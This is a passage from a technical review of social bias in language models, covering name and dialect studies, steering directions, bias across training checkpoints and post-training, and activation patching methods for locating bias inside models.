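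Tests that change only a person's name give weaker results. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of demographic indicators on a model's scores for freelancers. It did find small differences within subgroups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, for example, an Arabic-sounding name lowered the score by a further 0.011, while being a woman raised it by 0.014. A baseline statistical model already explained 90% of the variation in scores.

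*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) shows that bias depends on the task. When models invented names for people in various occupations, they rarely gave female names to orthopaedic surgeons but usually gave them to obstetricians and gynaecologists. They also used fewer surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for historically disadvantaged groups. When the models compared applicants using a clear job description, they showed little or no bias on average. A model can therefore have a strong association but make little use of it when it has better information.

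### A direction for perceived competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for associations of this kind inside models whose outputs seem even-handed. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set for a novice. They ran both through Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and recorded the running vector at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a direction, e, from novice to expert:

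$$e = \text{mean}(h_{\text{expert}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{novice}}) \qquad\qquad E = h_{\text{last}} \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

The expertise score E measures how far the vector at the last token of a new prompt points in that direction. As a check, Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence about the user's job to 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations. In nearly every occupation, E was higher when the job was relevant to the question.

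They then replaced the job with a demographic cue, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", or gave both the job and the cue. E varied between groups, but often not in line with stereotypes. In Gemma-2-2B, E was higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, it was high for low-income, Hispanic and Black users, and considerably lower for white men. Adding a relevant job usually reduced the differences in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

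Fuentes and Mueller measured the reading level of the answers by averaging two readability formulas, which use the length of words and sentences and the share of uncommon words. The reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income in all three models.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs miss biases inside the models, but the evidence is mixed. They describe the differences by race and gender as bias, although according to the caption of their main figure, those differences were not significant. They do report significant differences within particular occupations in their appendix. Income had a clearer effect, but it also appeared in the outputs.

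The causal test was to add a multiple of e to the running vector while the model worked. Moving it towards "expert" made answers harder to read, and moving it towards "novice" made them simpler. In the hiring test, the models answered yes or no to 111 résumés for an IT job, each with names that signalled different races and genders. These are the shares of applicants they accepted:

| Model | Moved towards expert | Unchanged | Moved towards novice |
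|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring decisions, but it is less certain that it normally does, especially in Llama-3-8B, where rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Adding a "collaboration" direction also raised that model's acceptance rate, to 100%, so the effect is not specific to competence.

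A second direction, derived from résumés that did or did not fit the job, also changed the acceptance rates. When Fuentes and Mueller subtracted this direction in Llama-3-8B, the acceptance rate fell to 2.7%.

Without any intervention, neither acceptance rates nor expertise scores differed significantly between Black and white applicants or between men and women. In Gemma-2-2B, the expertise scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07 across the four groups. The hiring test therefore gives no evidence of a hidden racial or gender bias. However, it could have missed a moderate bias, because the confidence intervals for Gemma-2-2B's acceptance rates extended about nine points in each direction.

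### Two explanations for a low ranking

A group could rank low because its language is rare in the training data and the model therefore handles it badly. African American English is rare there. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 collections of training text and found that the dialect made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automated filters it tested were also more likely to keep text in mainstream white English than text in African American English.

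A group could also rank low because its name or dialect often appears near negative words. This explanation still depends on frequency, but on how often two things occur together. Suppose a corpus mentions group A 1,000 times, 50 of them near "lazy", and group B 100,000 times, 1,000 of them near "lazy". The count is 20 times as high for B, but the share is 5% for A and 1% for B. A model that copied these shares exactly would link A to "lazy" five times as strongly, without favouring frequent pairs.

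The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If rarity is the cause | If negative association is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text with random errors | Rated as badly as the dialect, or worse | Rated less badly than the dialect |
| Models that process the dialect better | Smaller gap | Gap remains or grows |
| Common and rare names from the same group | Common names do better | Little difference, if both signal the group equally |

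Hofmann and colleagues ran the test with random errors on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They changed about a quarter of the words in the standard tweets by adding, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. They then compared the average score q of the adjectives that Americans had most often applied to African Americans in 1933 with that of the other adjectives. The difference was 0.097 for the dialect and 0.048 for the damaged text, so the stereotyped adjectives became about 10% more likely relative to the others with the dialect and about 5% more likely with the errors.

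The damaged text was much harder for the models to predict than the dialect. In GPT-2, perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was 882 for the damaged text and 339 for the dialect. If unfamiliar language were the whole cause, the damaged text should have produced the stronger stereotypes.

Text with random errors still produced about half the effect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some random errors, such as a missing "is", resemble the dialect. Misspelled text may also have negative associations of its own, since people often take it as a sign of carelessness or ignorance. An error that does not occur in the dialect, "he am going", had no significant effect.

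They also compared three dialects. The difference was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and a non-significant 0.006 for Indian English. This suggests the models do not treat all dialects alike. But the adjectives came from a study of stereotypes about African Americans, so the test could miss a different prejudice against speakers of Indian English. The comparison also did not control for how common each dialect is in the training data.

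The results on model size also count against rarity as the main cause. Larger models in the study predicted African American English better but linked it more strongly to the stereotyped adjectives. Oldenhof and colleagues similarly suggest that the strongest associations for Straattaal may partly reflect greater exposure to the variety and to what people say about it.

Oldenhof and colleagues also repeated their analysis with only the Straattaal words that each model could paraphrase correctly. The score fell by 0.08, so poor understanding may account for a small part of the association. Poor understanding could have a larger effect with more obscure words, because the original 75 were already the ones the models knew best.

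The evidence therefore favours negative association over rarity for African American English, but it is indirect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text such as mocking imitations of the dialect, but they did not count how often such text appears. Kondapally and colleagues, Oldenhof and colleagues, and Fuentes and Mueller did not compare their results with counts from the training data either. A direct test would check which words appear near the dialect in an open corpus and whether they predict the model's ratings, as Thaler and colleagues did for gender and occupations.

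None of these four studies tested attention either. Three measured only the models' outputs. Fuentes and Mueller measured the running vector, which combines the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, so the rankings could come from either or both.

### Common and uncommon names

Names allow a more direct test of frequency because the same group has both common and rare ones. In 2020, *You are grounded!* identified the treatment of very uncommon names as an important open question that would mostly affect minority groups. Common names can also have bad associations if a notorious person has them. In the paper's example, GPT2-XL produced the name of a white supremacist when given only the first name "Richard".

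Many experiments use names to signal race, but the chosen names can also differ in frequency. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) inserted 200 names into otherwise identical biographical texts. It started with the 1,000 most frequent names in each ethnic group and selected those most distinctive of the group. This makes the signal clear but does not ensure that the names are equally common across groups. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 first names by race, gender, frequency in the pre-training text and the number of tokens into which a model splits them.

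*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the effects of popularity and race separately. Models had to choose between two names, and a regression related the choice to the properties of both. In outline, it has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{second name})}{P(\text{first name})} = b + s + \sum_{k}\left(\beta_k\Delta_k + \gamma_k\Sigma_k\right)$$

where b is a general preference for one position, s allows for the wording of the prompt, and Δ and Σ are the difference and the sum of the two names' values on attribute k, such as popularity.

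The order of the names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds favoured the first name by a factor of 2.49 to 22.08, which means the model would choose the first of two otherwise evenly matched names 71% to 96% of the time. Gender came next, then age, popularity and race. Models were generally more likely to choose popular names and names that Americans associate with white people.

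A name's popularity therefore had a larger effect than race in this test. This is the most direct evidence here that frequency affects how models rank people, which would put groups with rarer names at a disadvantage. But a name's popularity in the population is only a proxy for its frequency in training text, where one celebrity's name can appear more often than the names of thousands of private citizens.

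## When in training do stereotypes appear, and does later training remove them?

To find out when a model learned to rank names or dialects, researchers have to test checkpoints as well as the finished model. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training, and a few developers publish whole series of them. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

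### How the scores change during pre-training

For each checkpoint, they ran StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to its counterpart:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\log P(\text{stereotyped}_i)}{\text{bytes}(\text{stereotyped}_i)} > \frac{\log P(\text{counterpart}_i)}{\text{bytes}(\text{counterpart}_i)}\right]$$

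The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so the formula divides each log-probability by the sentence's length in bytes.

The most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters whose pre-training took 1.9 million steps. These are its CrowS-Pairs scores in percent:

| Type of bias | Pairs | Untrained | Step 130,000 | End of pre-training | After post-training |
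|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 65 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47.4 | 63.2 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 70.8 |
| Race | 508 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.3 |
| Age | 91 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| Nationality | 216 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 40.9 |
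| Religion | 111 | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |

The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pre-training, and 12 of those points came in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of the total. It had already reached 58.4% by step 40,000, about 2% of the way through pre-training. The other models' scores also rose early and then leveled off.

A model with random weights gives every token nearly the same probability, so its score for a sentence depends mostly on how many bytes the tokens cover. The untrained scores are therefore not a neutral starting point, which is probably why the untrained model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs but only 21% of the religion pairs. Training more than doubled the religion percentage, but the finished model still preferred the counterpart more often.

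General language ability rose at the same time. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Yahia and colleagues report that inverse perplexity (roughly the probability the model typically gives the correct word) rose from zero to 0.15 by step 130,000. Across checkpoints, it correlated with the bias scores at 0.80 to 0.96. This is weak evidence of a common cause, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and these two later diverged. By the end of pre-training, the LAMBADA result had improved by another 39%, while the bias score had gained less than two points.

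Pythia 1B has checkpoints from the first steps of training, and its race score fell from 43.9% in the untrained model to 26.2% at step 64, then rose to 44.5% at step 256. Michaelov and colleagues found that models this early in training mainly learn how common each word is. Words for advantaged groups are more common in text, and the stereotyped sentence usually names the disadvantaged group. This version of CrowS-Pairs, unlike the original, includes the group words in the score, so learning word frequencies alone would lower it. If this explains the drop, a preference for frequent words at first worked against racial stereotypes, which appeared only when the model learned which words go together.

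### Do the preferences follow the training text?

To test whether stereotypes come from co-occurrence, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of each model's pre-training text, about 21 billion tokens in Pythia's case. For the Italian sentence pair, the quantity they need is

$$\Delta_{\text{PMI}} = \text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{lazy}) - \text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{diligent})$$

where words co-occur if they are at most 40 words apart. Suppose "lazy" appears a million times, 500 of them near "Italy", and "diligent" appears 200,000 times, 50 of them near "Italy". The shares are 0.05% and 0.025%, so the difference is log2 2, or 1. A positive difference means that the text favours the stereotype.

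They then checked whether the model's preference for the stereotype was stronger in pairs with a larger difference. They used a partial Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and removes the part of the ranking that a set of control variables can predict. There were four controls:

- how often the words that both sentences share occur in the corpus;
- the difference in frequency between the words that are not shared;
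- the sum of those frequencies;
- the difference in length between the sentences.

The frequency controls matter because the team added 1 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In a corpus of ten billion words, two words that each occur 999 times but never near each other would get a PMI of about 13.3, which looks like a very strong association. Adding 1 inflates the scores of rare words, and the controls remove at least part of this effect.

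Untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. It was also positive for most types of bias.

Yahia and colleagues plot the correlation but do not report its value. It could be statistically significant and still small, because with roughly 2,000 pairs a correlation of 0.05 would be enough for significance. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other accounts for, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 25% for one of 0.5. Some of the unexplained variation would be measurement error, since a count of two words misses synonyms and many of the test sentences are faulty.

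A correlation also cannot show that the text causes the preference. In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced those models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested for a causal effect by changing the text. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones during a late stretch that made up 7% of training, or 21% for one model. The models' scores on the targeted bias tests fell, with little loss on LAMBADA.

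This is fairly strong evidence that the frequency of gendered words affects gender bias, at least for that swap. It also means a bias can still change after it plateaus. The scores in OLMo 2 may have stayed level because the later text had the same skew as the earlier text.

### Ten models from the same text

If co-occurrence counts determined every bias, models trained on the same text would have the same biases. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made it possible to check this by retraining Pythia at five sizes with nine new random seeds each. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. Yahia and colleagues tested the original and the nine new versions of the 410-million-parameter model.

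The overall scores varied little, from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs (standard deviation 1.21 points) and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet (standard deviation 0.84 points). Scores on the CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance varied much more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

That category has only 72 pairs, so the spread amounts to 14 pairs. If each model's choice on each pair had been independent and random, with the average 57% chance of choosing the stereotype, the standard deviation would be 5.8 points. It was actually 5.9, so the wide spread is not evidence that stereotypes about appearance are especially unstable. But at least 14 pairs came out differently in two models trained on the same text, so the counts alone cannot have determined those results.

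The ten models averaged 51.3% overall on CrowS-Pairs, which looks almost unbiased because an unbiased model would score 50%, but that average includes 72.3% for disability and 38.0% for religion. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, so choosing a seed that scores well on one benchmark is not a reliable way to reduce bias.

### Twenty-five different training texts

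Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models with one billion parameters that differed only in their training text. Five of them used two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, alone or in a mixture:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| 25% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 75% | 63.5% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 61.9% | 59.2% |

On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either collection alone, which would be odd if a mixture averaged the associations of its parts. But the 95% confidence interval of each score extends about two points in both directions, and each recipe had only one model, so a different seed might have produced the 1.6-point gap between the last two rows. On CrowS-Pairs, scores rose with every increase in the share of DCLM-Baseline, though the step from 50% to 75% was tiny.

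Filtering had a clearer effect. Yahia and colleagues tested a model trained on only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, chosen by a classifier that rates educational value. It scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.2% for the model trained on the unfiltered collection, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The difference on StereoSet was only about two points.

Other changes to the training text had mixed results. A filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

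A model's design also affects its bias. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) describes experiments that added controlled amounts of bias to the training text. Different architectures responded differently, and some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately, so frequency alone does not determine how strong each bias becomes. Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI only for the corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, so it is still unknown how much of the difference between the 25 models comes from co-occurrence.

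### What later training leaves in place

After pre-training, OLMo 2 goes through several shorter stages. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on much less text. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers to instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct.

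The overall CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B stayed between 58% and just over 60% through all these stages. Scores for individual types of bias changed more, with nationality rising by 4.6 points and race falling by 3.2 between the end of pre-training and the end of post-training.

Yahia and colleagues also measured the strength of the preferences as the average gap in log-probability between the two StereoSet sentences. On items about professions, post-training widened the gap by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5. It narrowed the gap by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, though that change was not statistically significant. Their patching experiments suggest that post-training also left the internal basis of these preferences much the same.

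One likely reason is that post-training changed the weights very little. The median cosine similarity between matching weight matrices before and after post-training was at least 0.987 in all three models. But small changes in weights can still have a large effect on a model's answers.

Covert dialect bias seems equally hard to remove. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with three preference-training methods, including DPO, mainly on Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They then measured bias against African American English with Hofmann and colleagues' method.

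Before this training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with the dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. All three methods left the pattern largely intact. So did longer training, other preference datasets, and preference data that Barnhart and colleagues had translated into the dialect. A second model, Mistral, started with a different pattern and also kept it. Associations with explicit mentions of race changed more easily.

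Barnhart and colleagues also conclude that applying SFT before DPO makes biases more rigid. DPO alone raised the adjectives' average association with the dialect by 0.175, or about 19% in relative probability. With SFT first, the increase was 0.053, or about 5%. But these averages combine favourable and unfavourable adjectives, so they measure how far the scores moved, not whether the model became fairer.

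The main preference data rewarded helpful and harmless answers in general, not equal treatment of dialects, so the experiment provides little evidence about training that targets dialect bias directly. Kondapally and colleagues tried such training, and in side-by-side ratings it widened the gap between dialects on more traits than it narrowed.

### Where the biases of a fine-tuned model come from

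To separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different seeds, then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. Most of these are errors of judgement, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in the question, but stereotyping is also included.

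Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which is evidence against the instruction data as the main source of the biases. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two instruction datasets gave a similar result. This check matters because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training text, and any of these differences could make each model's versions resemble one another.

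Fine-tuning can have a sizeable effect even when patterns are similar. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score for logically valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32 after the developers' own fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pre-training creates latent tendencies and that fine-tuning affects how they show up in behaviour. If so, a pre-trained model with a bias score near zero may still show the bias later.

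### Stories with more women

Post-training can change what a model writes much more than it changes scores on sentence pairs. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the characters' gender, and a second model classified the gender of each main character. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR.

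If half of the characters in an occupation were women at first, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so the further increase after SFT is less certain than the initial increase from the base model to SFT. However, part of that initial increase may come from a change of prompt, because the base model continued the opening of a first-person text, while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story.

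The fine-tuning data does not explain the shift towards women. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the SFT data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. A model that followed those co-occurrences would have written about more men. Thaler and colleagues also found a large shift towards women in an earlier OLMo model, but they thought the later training data might explain it.

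Occupational stereotypes persisted even though more women appeared in the stories. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Tripling the odds raises a share of 90% to about 96%, but a share of 1% only to about 3%. Gadhia and colleagues also found that post-training introduced a new difference when the prompt did state the gender. Stories about men became much more varied in content, while stories about women became slightly more varied after SFT and showed no significant change from the base model after DPO or RLVR.

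### Why probabilities and answers can disagree

Other studies found that post-training makes answers less biased. For example, Thaler and colleagues found that instruction tuning partly reduced the gender imbalance in what OLMo wrote about occupations. These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that post-training barely changes scores on sentence pairs.

Suppose someone asks a model whether Italians or Norwegians are lazier, and post-training teaches it to decline such questions:

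| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Italians | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Norwegians | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Declines to choose | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The share of stereotyped answers falls from 60% to 1.5%, which is an improvement for people who use the model as a chatbot. But "Italians" is still three times as likely as "Norwegians", so a test that compares these two probabilities would find no change. A program that accepts only these two nationalities as answers would get the stereotype 75% of the time before and after the later training.

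*Silenced Biases* criticises question-and-answer tests because they can count a refusal as fairness while the model's unfair preferences remain. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the bias a model expresses from the bias it encodes.

Post-training can reduce bias on explicit tests while increasing it on implicit ones. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues found that models trained to follow human values appeared unbiased when a test asked about race explicitly, but showed stronger stereotypes in word-association tasks than models without that training. They attribute this to the trained models failing to represent race when the context is ambiguous, such as when "black" could mean a race or a colour. Without that representation, the safeguards the models learned are not activated.

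Refusals cannot explain the shift towards women in OLMo's stories, because those models did write about someone. A more likely reason is that post-training mostly teaches a model how to respond to requests. The sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain no request, so what the model learns may not carry over to the probabilities it gives to isolated sentences.

Tests of answers can also miss a bias because the model is bad at the test. Yahia and colleagues used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. Its bias score is the following, leaving out answers that choose "unknown":

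$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{all answers that name a person}} - 1$$

The stereotyped answer is A, B or C equally often. A model that always picks A therefore names the stereotyped person about as often as the other one, and its score is close to zero whatever associations it has learned. OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favored particular letters, even after post-training, so their near-zero scores are not evidence of fairness.

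Forced choices can reveal associations that don't appear in free answers, though the direction of these associations depends on the task. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that take images as well as text. When a person's gender was clear, the models usually identified it correctly. When it was ambiguous and they had to choose, some or most of them labelled even florists, nurses and preschool teachers as male, although their internal representations associated these jobs with women. The asymmetry was already present in the base models, and post-training amplified it.

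## Where inside the model do interpretability methods find social bias?

In the explanation of the Italian example above, early feed-forward layers supply the association with "Italy" and attention carries it forward. To test this, researchers have to change the model's internal values and see what happens to the output. Reading the values is not enough, because a layer can contain information that the model never uses.

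Activation patching is a common way to locate social bias inside a model. It copies an internal value, or activation, from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

### Patching one pair of sentences

Yahia and colleagues use three runs for "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and another three for the version with "diligent":

- In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as written, and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
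- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of "Italy", which disrupts whatever the word would have triggered.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one of the saved activations back, such as the running vector at "Italy" after the first block.

For each kind of run, they calculate how strongly the model prefers the stereotype:

$$L = \log P(\text{stereotyped sentence}) - \log P(\text{counterpart})$$

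Each log-probability is an average over the sentence's tokens, and L is then averaged over all sentence pairs. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose L is 0.24 in the clean run, 0.14 in the corrupted run and 0.21 after restoring one activation. The noise removed 0.10 and the restoration brought back 0.07, so the NIE is 0.7. A value of 0 means restoring the activation made no difference, and a negative value means it moved the preference further from its original level.

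The denominator contains only the part of the preference that depends on the subject. In OLMo 2 1B, the average preference on gender items was 0.241, and adding noise that kept the model from processing the subject properly lowered it by 0.096, or 40%. Some of the remaining 60% probably reflects a general preference for one word over the other. Patching leaves out much of this general preference, which is an advantage over the plain StereoSet score.

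### The nurse and the man

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) first applied the method to social bias. They borrowed the idea from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect one. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

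In their example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the measure of bias is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1, which is more than 90 times as large.

Vig and colleagues find the indirect effect of a single attention head by keeping the prompt about the nurse but giving that head the output it would have had for "The man said that". If the ratio rises a lot, the head carries much of the effect. This method finds activations that are enough to disturb a preference. Yahia and colleagues do the opposite, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to find activations that are enough to restore the preference.

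Vig and colleagues found that a small part of GPT-2 accounted for much of the gender effect. According to the summary in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), only a few attention heads had a high indirect effect. Some components strengthened each other's effects, while others worked fairly independently. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is surprising in a non-linear network. Larger models had larger gender effects. The findings also held for two other models that predict the next token and, less clearly, for three masked language models.

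These results reflect grammatical gender as much as stereotypes. A head that helps the model continue "the man said that" with "he" would get a high score, even though this behavior is correct and useful. The test can identify components that process gender, and some of these may produce the stereotype about nurses, but the word "man" makes it hard to separate the stereotype from grammatical gender.

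### Early layers in four models

Yahia and colleagues traced gender, race and profession bias in four small models. Besides the whole running vector, they restored the outputs of feed-forward or attention layers in several neighbouring layers at once, since a single layer's output may have too small an effect to measure. These are the results for gender at the subject token, before any post-training:

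| Model | Preference removed by noise | NIE, running vector | NIE, feed-forward | NIE, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 1B | 29% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The running vector is taken after the first block. The feed-forward and attention figures cover the first three layers, or the first four in Qwen2.5. Results for race and profession were mostly similar, although early attention had a larger effect on race in Pythia, at 0.27.

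In Llama 3.2 and Pythia, restoring early feed-forward outputs brought back most of the lost preference, while restoring attention outputs brought back little. In Qwen2.5, restoring either one brought back about three quarters of it. Those two fractions add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Qwen2.5 seems to have two overlapping routes, and restoring one largely makes up for the damage to the other.

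Choe and colleagues found a similar difference between LLaMA and Qwen models when they studied facts. A model may therefore process a stereotype such as "Italy is full of lazy people" much as it processes a fact such as "Madrid is located in Spain". But both teams added noise to the subject, so their results could agree partly because they used the same method.

OLMo 2 is harder to explain, because restoring the running vector recovered 0.70, while restoring the output of either type of layer recovered no more than 0.14. The noise may be one reason, because restoring the running vector removes it at that position, while restoring a layer's output leaves the noisy embedding in the sum. Yahia and colleagues scaled the noise to each model's embeddings, which gave it a standard deviation of 0.492 in OLMo 2 and 0.065 to 0.081 in the others. If OLMo 2's early layers do not have correspondingly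 large outputs, the noise would still dominate the sum after those outputs are restored.

### What the subject token can reveal about attention

These figures cover only the start of the path from "Italy" to "lazy". The subject is the first word of the Italian sentence, so attention at that position can use only that word and, in some models, a start marker. When only one position is available, the softmax gives it a weight of 1, whatever its score. A high attention figure for such a sentence would reflect how the value matrix transforms "Italy", not which words receive the most weight.

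The low figures for the other three models do not mean that they produce stereotypes without attention. The model chooses between "lazy" and "diligent" at the preceding word, "of", and only attention can bring information there from "Italy". This step could be tested by restoring attention outputs at "of" or at the words before it. For later tokens, Yahia and colleagues present results only for the running vector, and these results cannot isolate the effect of attention.

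The experiment therefore supports the first half of the explanation, that feed-forward layers process the subject, in Llama 3.2 and Pythia. The second half follows from the architecture, but how much the attention weights strengthen or weaken the stereotype has not been measured.

### The same locations after post-training

Yahia and colleagues also used patching to compare models before and after post-training. They took clean activations from the pre-trained model and put them into the corrupted run of its post-trained version, then did the same in the other direction. If post-training had changed how a model represents the subject, the other model's activations should have worked less well than its own.

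Borrowed activations and the model's own worked almost equally well. At the subject token after the first block, the NIE differed by at most 0.024 between the two, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The locations of the effects were also similar before and after post-training. Across all layers and the three token positions examined, the largest gap in NIE between the two stages was 0.17, for profession bias in Llama 3.2.

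Yahia and colleagues compared the post-trained OLMo 2 with the last checkpoint from mid-training rather than with the released base model. The post-trained weights closely matched that checkpoint but had almost no similarity to those of the released base model, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A comparison with the released base model would have mixed the effects of post-training with the differences between two separate sets of weights.

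The result is less surprising because post-training changed the weights so little. The first block's output at the subject token depends on the subject's embedding and a few weight matrices, and these were nearly the same in both versions. The similarity in later layers is better evidence that post-training preserved the path.

### Noise or another word

How researchers corrupt the input can change where they find an effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting the input with random noise and replacing its subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, which almost disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

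The two methods also identified different attention heads in a task where the model completes sentences with the right name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because it creates inputs unlike anything in training. They recommend replacing words instead, though they do not dismiss results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave the sharper peak.

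*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that results from noise depend heavily on how much noise the researcher adds. It also explains that the choice of replacement matters because patching finds only components that respond to the change. If "Norway" replaces "Italy", patching misses a component that recognises both words as countries, because it behaves the same in both runs. Noise removes the information that the word is a country as well as which country it is.

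Replacement is better suited to studying a stereotype about Italians, because it isolates what the model associates with Italy but not with Norway. The parts of the network that Yahia and colleagues identified may include some that only detect a country, a gender or a job.

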